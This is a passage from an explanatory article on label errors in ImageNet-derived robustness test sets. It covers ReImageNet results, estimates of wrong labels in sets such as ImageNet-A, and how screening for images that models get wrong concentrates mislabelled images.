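| SigLIP 2, largest | Image-text | 89.7% | 85.9% | 93.4% | 96.1% |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 89.0% | 81.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
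| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 88.8% | 79.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 90.8% | 84.9% | 90.4% | 86.3% |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.5% | 87.3% | 93.0% | 95.4% |

Every model did worse on drawings and toys. The language models lost the least, and Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps with stylised pictures, but the evidence for this is mixed. The image-text models lost 3.7 to 4.2 points, about the same as EVA-02, which was also the most accurate model on these images. The margin of error for the language models is about 4 points, so their losses of 1 to 2 points could be chance. Some of the language models' mistakes also come from matching free descriptions to class names. These affect photographs as well as drawings, which may make the difference between the two look smaller.

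The results for text are clearer. All the language and image-text models gained at least 6 points, and Qwen3-VL gained nearly 16, while the two EfficientNets lost 4 to 7. EVA-02 gained 4 points, but it isn't a typical supervised model. Anzaku and colleagues describe the EVA method as training a model to reproduce features from CLIP, so EVA-02 may have learned something about text before it trained on ImageNet labels.

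For reflections, most differences are within the margin of error.

The groups also contain different mixtures of classes. For example, every picture of a triceratops is a drawing, model or other representation, so a classifier that recognises dinosaurs well will seem good at handling drawings. Comparing drawings and photographs of the same class would remove this problem, but many classes have too few drawings.

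### Objects without their surroundings

ReImageNet's boxes let researchers test whether models recognise an object without its surroundings. Volkov and colleagues cut out all 96,051 boxes, which cover 33% of the image on average, and gave each crop to the models. In the table, "at least one object" means the model recognised one or more of an image's crops.

| Model | Whole image | Largest object | Every object | At least one object |
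|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 69.8% | 59.7% | 81.7% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 89.0% | 82.2% | 71.4% | 93.0% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.5% | 55.4% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 79.6% | 63.7% | 90.9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.5% | 79.5% | 59.1% | 90.7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 92.2% |

EVA-02 lost 33 points when it had to recognise every object in the crop test, and ended up behind Gemma 4, which lost 16. The test removes an object's surroundings, but it also requires models to recognise small objects enlarged from a few pixels, whereas a model that sees the whole image can name whichever object is easiest. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that EVA-02 relies on surroundings. When the models saw only the largest object, EVA-02 lost 11 points and still beat Gemma 4 by 11. Volkov and colleagues think supervised models do badly on tight crops because they learned from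 full images.

EVA-02 also lost 14 points on the looser crops, which contain one annotated object each, even though these crops cover 82% of the image on average. An image with only one box needs no cropping, so the loss must come mostly from images with several objects. To measure the effect of surroundings alone, researchers could blank out everything around an object while keeping its original size and position.

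### Estimating label errors in other test sets

Nobody has relabelled all the popular robustness tests as thoroughly as ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in six of them by looking for images where two very different models, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2, agree with each other but not with the label. For example, the label "pier" is suspect if both models classify the image as "suspension bridge".

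The models can also share a mistake. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often the shared answer was wrong on ImageNet, using ReImageNet's labels and only the classes in the other test set. Let A be the number of images in the new set on which the models agree, e_new the share of those on which their answer differs from the label, and e_ref the share of shared answers that are wrong on ImageNet. Then

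estimated number of wrong labels = (e_new − e_ref) × A

ImageNet-A, for example, has 7,500 images, and the models agree with each other on 3,541. Their answer differs from the label for 14.80% of these, compared with 2.57% on ImageNet. The estimate is the difference, 12.23% of 3,541, or 433 images, which is 5.8% of the whole set.

| Test set | Images | Models agree | e_new | e_ref | Estimated wrong labels | Share of the set |
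|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 30,000 | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 50,889 | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet (objects in homes) | 18,574 | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 | 2.3% |
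| CounterAnimal (animals, some against unusual backgrounds) | 13,334 | 10,444 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 | 2.2% |

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the method can't find wrong labels on images where the models disagree or both repeat the wrong label. The table suggests that the newer sets contain errors, but not that they contain more than ImageNet did. Volkov and colleagues conclude that the newer sets amplify ImageNet's errors, since e_new is 1.7 to 5.8 times e_ref, but e_ref measures the models' mistakes after people had corrected ImageNet's labels. The original labels were wrong for 12.1% of the images, more than the estimate for any of the six sets.

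If label errors were equally common in each test set, correcting them would raise a model's score on each by a similar amount, so the drop in score used to measure robustness would stay about the same.

The method may also count some images whose labels are correct. ReImageNet accepts any class in an image, while the other sets usually accept one. If an image labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, and both models answer "desk", the answer counts as correct on ImageNet but as a sign of a wrong label on ImageNetV2. This could inflate the estimate for ImageNetV2 considerably, since about half of its images have several labels. Researchers could check this by comparing the shared answers with Anzaku and colleagues' labels.

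### Do models share more mistakes on harder images?

The method also assumes that a shared answer is equally likely to be wrong on both sets. That is doubtful for a set like ImageNet-A, whose creators kept only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

Suppose the two models are both right on 750 of 1,000 ordinary images, give the same wrong answer on 20, and give different answers on the other 230. When they agree, they are wrong 2.6% of the time, as on ImageNet. Now suppose they are both right on only 400 of 1,000 harder images, all correctly labelled. If they again give the same wrong answer on 8% of the remaining images, that is 48 of the 600, and their shared answers are wrong 10.7% of the time. The method would estimate about 36 wrong labels per 1,000 images, or about 270 in a set the size of ImageNet-A, although every label is right.

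ReImageNet's own results suggest that this problem is real. On images with one class and a correct original label, GPT-5.4 is wrong 19.1% of the time and SigLIP 2 5.8%. On images with one class and a wrong original label, which tend to be harder, they are wrong 53.9% and 57.4% of the time. These figures limit how far the models' mistakes can overlap:

| Images with one class | Both models right | Both models wrong | Both wrong for each time both are right |
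|---|---|---|---|
| Original label correct | 75% to 81% | 0% to 5.8% | At most 0.07 |
| Original label wrong | 0% to 43% | 11% to 54% | At least 1.27 |

The ratio in the last column is at least 18 times higher for the harder images. Shared answers would be equally reliable in both groups only if the models were at least 18 times less likely to choose the same wrong class when both fail on a harder image. That seems very unlikely, especially since the original label is often a natural mistake for both models.

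Some of these apparent mistakes are probably errors in ReImageNet's labels. In the earlier study with GPT-4o, annotators rejected about a quarter of the single-class corrections when they rechecked them. But even if both models were right on a quarter of these images that count as mistakes under ReImageNet's labels, the ratio would still be about six times higher than for the correctly labelled images.

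The estimate of 433 for ImageNet-A could therefore be too high or too low, and a human audit of the set gives more direct evidence. The assumption is safer for ImageNetV2, whose images are much more like the originals. Volkov and colleagues could also test the method by applying it to ImageNet's original labels and comparing the estimate with the 6,036 errors their annotators found.

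## Test sets built from images that models get wrong

ImageNet-A is hard for models because its creators removed every image that their ResNet-50 networks classified correctly. Test builders use this kind of filter, a failure screen, when models score so well on an existing test that it is little help in finding their remaining weaknesses. But a model is also marked wrong when the label is wrong, so a failure screen can keep mislabelled images along with hard ones.

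### How builders choose the images

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted to remove images that models can classify from a spurious cue, such as the green pasture around a cow. The researchers chose 200 ImageNet classes, leaving out rare and overlapping ones, so that confusing any two of them would be a serious mistake. They then built ImageNet-A in four steps:

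1. They downloaded pictures of each class from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
2. They ran two ResNet-50s, both limited to the 200 classes, on ten crops of each picture. They deleted the picture if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, such as Persian cats mistaken for lynxes.
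4. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear pictures that showed only one of them.

The researchers started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies. They kept the 8,925 that the networks got wrong, then cut these to 1,452 by limiting how often the same confusion could appear. The students picked 80 of those. They could have picked hundreds more with more time, so not all the pictures they left out were faulty.

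The finished set has 7,500 images. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of them right, while the researchers estimated that the students would get about 90%. In 2026, the best of 103 classifiers in *Hard or Mislabeled?* reached a similar level, getting 91.5% right on a sample of 600.

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) kept an image only if CLIP misclassified all 324 crops of it, which combined 36 zoom levels with nine positions. This rule was meant to exclude images that models get wrong because of how the picture is framed. The researchers had found that even AlexNet could classify 90% of ImageNet's validation images if it tried 324 crops of each and only one had to be right. Guessing would work for about a third of the images with that many attempts, but the result still suggests that framing causes many failures. The researchers applied the rule to ImageNet, five related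 test sets, and ImageNet images with added noise, fog and other disturbances.

This left 13,925 images, and the researchers knew that many labels were doubtful. They removed 295 images that were plainly unusable, including an all-black one labelled "great white shark". The first author flagged another 3,133 as ambiguous, and the team dropped 2,280 of these after annotators voted on them. They also removed 370 images from overlapping classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which left 10,980. The researchers estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong.

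The best classifier they tested scored 39.0% on ImageNet-Hard. CLIP scored 1.9%, a version of it for larger images scored 2.0%, and the best OpenCLIP model scored 15.9%. The screen therefore seems to lower the scores of CLIP and closely related models more than those of other models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found the same effect in language tests that people had written to defeat a particular model, so such tests can't fairly compare that model with others.

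Using several models to select images makes a test less dependent on any one of them. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, generated pictures of objects with unlikely backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. They kept those that four models all misclassified, then had people check them. As they raised the number of screening models from one to eight, the accuracy of new models on the remaining images fell, though more slowly after four. They took this as a sign that the images were hard for models in general, but wrong labels would have the same effect, because a new model that recognises the object will also disagree with the label.

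### An earlier warning

*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) had already examined the images that all models miss. It compared 11 very different models, including CLIP, a vision transformer and a self-supervised network. At least ten of the 11 classified 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, which the paper calls "trivial", and at least ten misclassified another 11.5%, which it calls "impossible". These images are "impossible" only for the models, and people might find them easy.

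Meding and colleagues concluded that label errors strengthen this pattern but don't cause it. They identified the errors with the methods and data of Northcutt and colleagues, which miss many of them. Even so, a follow-up experiment suggests that errors are common among the "impossible" images. The researchers drew 100 images each from the trivial, impossible and intermediate groups, removed those with known label errors, and cut the groups to an equal size of 57. One group, presumably the impossible images, had therefore lost about 43% of its images to label errors, compared with about 6% of the whole validation set that is mislabelled by the same list.

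For the images left in the experiment, eight observers judged how many kinds of object each one contained and how oddly it showed them. "Impossible" images tended to contain more kinds of object and to show them more oddly. Images that every model misses are therefore a mixture of label errors, crowded scenes and unusual views.

### Replaying the screens on relabelled images

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Haolin Guo, Meta, November 2026) measures how much of this mixture is label errors. Guo ran a failure screen on ImageNet's validation images, then looked up the images that passed it, the survivors, in two relabellings, with ReImageNet as the main answer key and ReaL as the second. Guo used 103 classifiers, of which 67 were supervised models, 22 were image-text models, and 14 had learned from much larger collections before training on ImageNet's labels.

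Guo left out 1,088 images that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about. Of the other 48,912 labels, 5,410 (11.1%) are wrong. This is slightly below the 12.1% that Volkov and colleagues report, probably because of the omitted images.

The strictest screen keeps only the images that 66 supervised classifiers all get wrong. Of the 1,833 such images with a clear annotation, 61% have a wrong label. Only 11% are what someone building a test set wants, an image of a single, correctly labelled object whose class none of the models names. For 71% of the images kept, at least one model names a class that is in the picture.

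The 61% could be somewhat too high, because images that 66 models get wrong may also confuse annotators. ReImageNet's annotators also saw suggestions from a model, and on these images the suggestions would usually have differed from the original label. ReaL gives an even higher figure, 69%, but its candidate labels also came from models.

A separate check suggests that wrong labels really are more common among images that models get wrong. Guo had two multimodal language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge labels on some of the same images, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. By this measure, 7.5% of labels were wrong in a random sample and 40.3% were wrong among images that eight classifiers had all missed. ReImageNet's figures for these images are 11.0% and 50.7%, so the share rises about fivefold in both cases. The judges chose from lists that included models'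 suggestions, but in a test on about 150 images, hiding the suggestions lowered the share of labels they rejected only from 38% to 35%.

### Why wrong labels build up

Four quantities describe what a screen does. Let N be the number of images, W the number with wrong labels, S the number of survivors, and S_W the number of survivors with wrong labels. Then

- π = W/N is the share of wrong labels in the whole set,
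- f = S/N is the share of images that survive,
- c = S_W/W is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive,
- θ = S_W/S is the share of wrong labels among the survivors.

The number of wrongly labelled survivors is S_W = cW = cπN, and the total number of survivors is S = fN. Dividing one by the other gives

θ = πc / f

A screen therefore raises the share of wrong labels whenever c is larger than f, that is, when it keeps wrongly labelled images at a higher rate than images in general.

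For the screen with 66 classifiers, π is 11.06%, f is 3.75% and θ is 61%, so c is 0.61 × 0.0375 / 0.1106, or about 21%. This means that about 1,118 of the 5,410 wrongly labelled images survive. The other 715 survivors come from the 43,502 correctly labelled images, of which 1.6% survive. A wrongly labelled image is therefore about 13 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one.

Even this screen removes nearly four-fifths of the wrongly labelled images, because it excludes an image if any one model predicts ImageNet's wrong label. Wrong labels still make up a larger share of the images that remain, because the screen removes an even higher proportion of the correctly labelled ones.

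The same calculation works for other screens. The last two columns of the table follow from Guo's published figures.

| Screen | Images that survive | Wrong labels among survivors | Wrongly labelled images that survive | Correctly labelled images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 28% | 59% | 19% |
| At least 50 of 66 models fail | 11.5% | 42% | 44% | 7% |
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 10.8% | 41% | 40% | 7% |
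| All 66 models fail | 3.7% | 61% | 21% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: CLIP fails on 324 crops | 3.3% | 54% | 16% | 1.7% |

These figures come from Guo's use of the rules on ImageNet's validation images. They don't measure the finished ImageNet-D or ImageNet-Hard, whose builders used other images and had people check the images that remained after filtering.

Strict screens also resemble methods for finding label errors. Guo ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 models gave to the original label, then took the same number of lowest-ranked images as had survived the screen. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, close to the 61% among images that survived the screen. Northcutt and colleagues had people check images with low scores of this kind, whereas a failure screen uses them as the test set.

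### Predicting the share of wrong labels

Guo found that the share of wrong labels depends mostly on how few images survive, and less on how the builder made the screen strict. A power law describes the relationship. If log c = a + β log f, then substituting c into the identity gives

θ = π eᵃ f^(β−1)

Guo fitted this curve to screens made from the 66 supervised models, fitting a and β separately for different kinds of screen. For screens that require more models to fail, a is 0.389 and β is 0.581. ImageNet-D's rule lets through 10.8% of the images, so the predicted share of wrong labels is 0.1106 × 1.476 × 0.108^(−0.419), or 41.5%, compared with a measured share of 41.4%.

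Under this curve, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of 2^(1−β), about 1.34, each time the number of survivors halves. The factor is 1.49 if the builder gives one model more random crops to fail on, but only 1.24 for zoomed crops. With 324 attempts, a model will often give the original label at least once even if that label is wrong, perhaps because a crop frames a similar object.

The curve also works for models that were not part of the fit. Its average error was 2.4 percentage points both for 213 screens made from the image-text models and for 181 made from the models with larger training sets. This result shows that different models fail on similar images, as Meding and colleagues had found. But all of these screens used the same images, so the result is weak evidence of how well the curve will do on a new collection.

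| Screen | Predicted wrong labels | Measured wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, 200 classes | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNetV2: one ResNet-50 fails | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNetV2: at least 50 of 66 models fail | 33.5% | 42.8% |
| ImageNetV2: all 66 models fail | 45.7% | 66.7% |

ImageNet-A's rule gives far fewer wrong labels than the curve predicts. Guo applied the rule to the 10,000 validation images of its 200 classes, using one of the two original kinds of ResNet-50. Only 2.3% of the images passed, a rate that corresponds to a very selective screen on the curve. When Guo allowed the model's predictions to come from all 1,000 classes, 6.9% passed and 28% of these had wrong labels, within 4 points of the prediction.

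By the identity, limiting the classes cuts the share of wrongly labelled images that pass the screen from about 30% to 9%, and the share of correctly labelled ones from about 5% to 2%. Both fall by roughly two-thirds, so the screen becomes stricter without becoming much more selective for errors. Suppose a picture of a suspension bridge is mislabelled "pier", and the list of classes includes "pier" but not "suspension bridge". A model that would have answered "suspension bridge" may now answer "pier", which matches the label, so the image drops out. Correctly labelled images drop out in the same way when the model's wrong answer is no longer on the list.

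**On CIFAR-10**, the curve predicts too few wrong labels and was off by 10.1 points on average. Only 0.8% of the test labels differ from the most common human vote, but about half of the images left by the strictest screens are mislabelled. One screen left 13 images, of which 7 had wrong labels. The best CIFAR-10 models rarely miss a correctly labelled image, so a strict screen leaves few images besides the mislabelled ones. With so few images left, though, each figure is very uncertain.

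Guo tested the curve on a new set of images, ImageNetV2, using the relabelling by Anzaku and colleagues to identify wrong labels. The predicted share of wrong labels is accurate for the mildest screen but 21 percentage points too low for the strictest. About 41% of the set's wrongly labelled images remain after the strictest screen, twice the share for ImageNet's validation images. One possible reason is that ImageNetV2's builders removed wrong labels by hand, so those left may differ from the errors that the models learned in training. The prediction error also depends on the answer key. When Guo used the two language models as judges, 53% of the images left by the strictest screen had wrong labels, slightly below the 58% predicted with that key.

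The curve did better on VQA v2, a test in which models answer questions about pictures. Each question has ten human answers, and Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than five people had given it. This applied to 19% of the questions overall and 66% of those that six models all failed. The curve was off by only 1.6 points on average, but an answer isn't necessarily wrong because people disagree about it.

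### What is in the published test sets

Half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, so Guo could look up most of those images in ReImageNet. Of the 5,464 with a clear annotation, 1,772 (32%) have no correct label among the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts. This is more than twice the 14.7% that Taesiri and colleagues estimated for the whole set, though they don't explain how. It is well below the 54% in Guo's replay, so the cleaning by Taesiri and colleagues probably removed many errors.

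No relabelling covers the other half of ImageNet-Hard or ImageNet-A. Guo had one volunteer label 200 images from each without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer marked 28% of all the items as unclear. On images with known answers, the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but never rejected a correct one, so the volunteer's count of wrong labels is more likely to be too low than too high.

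| Test set | Images the volunteer could decide | Wrong labels | 95% confidence interval | Corrected for missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard, images not from ImageNet | 143 | 41% | 33–48% | 57% |
| ImageNet-A | 140 | 10% | 5–16% | 14% |

Some of the 41% may be correct labels. The volunteer rejected 66% of the labels from ObjectNet, though this figure is based on only 32 images. ObjectNet's photographers knew what each object was, so its labels may be right even if nobody can recognise the object in the picture. Across both halves of ImageNet-Hard, an estimated 36% of labels are wrong, or 44% after correcting for wrong labels the volunteer missed.

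ImageNet-A has no measurable excess of wrong labels compared with ImageNet. Its rate of wrong labels is 10%, close to the 11.1% for all of ImageNet, and ImageNet's 6.5% for the same 200 classes also lies within the confidence interval. A moderate excess is still possible, since the corrected rate is 14% and the volunteer could not decide on 60 of the 200 images. The result is consistent with the lower bound of 5.8% that Volkov and colleagues estimated by comparing two models' answers.

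Hand selection probably helped a lot to keep ImageNet-A clean. Graduate students had to choose images that clearly matched their labels, while most of ImageNet-Hard's images stayed in unless the first author had flagged them. AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool a model, also suggests that careful selection helps. Although a model got its questions wrong, a smaller share of its answers are disputed than in VQA v2 (10.5% against 19.2%). Its builders kept a question only if at least two people agreed that it could be answered from the picture.

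The two language models could not have replaced the volunteer. They found only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found in ImageNet-A, though they found about two-thirds of those in ImageNet-Hard's other sources.

### What correction does to the scores

Correcting ImageNet-Hard's answers can raise scores a lot or hardly at all, depending on what happens to the original labels. The table shows results for the best of the 103 models on the ImageNet half.

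| Corrected scoring | Images | Score with original answers | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept ReImageNet's classes as well as the original answers | 5,464 | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Accept only ReImageNet's classes | 4,767 | 64.3% | 65.3% |

The stricter scoring leaves out images with no ImageNet class. The model gains credit for 26% of its former mistakes, about 9% of the images. It loses credit for 13% of its former successes, about 8% of the images, because it had repeated a label whose class isn't in the image. These changes nearly cancel out, and the remaining gain of 1 point could be chance. The score can therefore stay similar even when different answers count as right, as happened with EVA-02 on the full validation set.

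The stricter scoring changes the ranking of models little. Guo measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models and ranges from −1 if all pairs reverse to 1 if all keep their order. Here τ is 0.93, so about 96% of pairs keep their order, and no model in the top ten moves by more than two places. CLIP, which was used to build the screen, ranks last of 103 on the original answers. It rises only to 98th when Guo adds corrected answers for the whole benchmark, so better labels don't remove its disadvantage.

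Effective robustness changes more. Taori and colleagues treat test sets screened for images that models get wrong as a separate kind of distribution shift, and the labels can matter a lot for these sets. With the original labels, the 22 image-text models score 3.7 points below what their ImageNet accuracy predicts, but with the corrected labels they score 2.1 points above it. Correcting the labels therefore makes these models look more robust than supervised ones instead of less.

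The change of sign is weaker evidence than the direction of the change. On the ImageNet half, where the corrections come from people, the figure rises from −12.5 to −8.4 and stays negative. The other corrections come from the two language models, which chose from candidate classes that an image-text model helped suggest. These corrections could favour models similar to that one. Guo left out the three models that made the suggestions and got almost the same result, but other image-text models may well give the same answers as the image-text model among those three.

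### Building a cleaner test

Builders can look for this problem before they release a test. A careful version of Guo's procedure has three steps.

1. Replay the screen on ImageNet's relabelled validation images and count the wrong labels among the survivors. If the screen allows only some of the classes, replay it with all 1,000 as well. It is worth reporting the result under both ReImageNet and ReaL, since they sometimes disagree. Guo plans to release a tool for this, called ScreenAudit. Its predictions come with a range of ±4 points, but this is based on ImageNet's own images and may be much too narrow for a new collection.

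2. Check the survivors by hand, preferably with several people who know the classes and don't see the models' answers. If there are too many images to check, a random sample will show how serious the problem is. With 200 images and 30% wrong labels, the margin of error is about 6 points. Some images with known answers should be mixed in to measure how many errors the annotators miss. Language models can help only if the builder has first tested them on the same kind of images.

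3. Publish scores on the original and the corrected answers. The corrected score should leave out images with no valid class and give no credit for wrong original labels. The builder should also mark the models that took part in the screen, because their scores aren't comparable with the others.

A test set checked by hand is smaller but can still be hard. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 supervised models got wrong and kept those that both relabellings confirm as showing only the labelled class. The other 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on the unchecked images and 44% on the confirmed ones, compared with 79% on the whole validation set. Some of the rise comes from removing images with several objects. Only 444 images were left, about 1 in 13, so building a test set of several thousand would require starting with tens of thousands of images that models get wrong.
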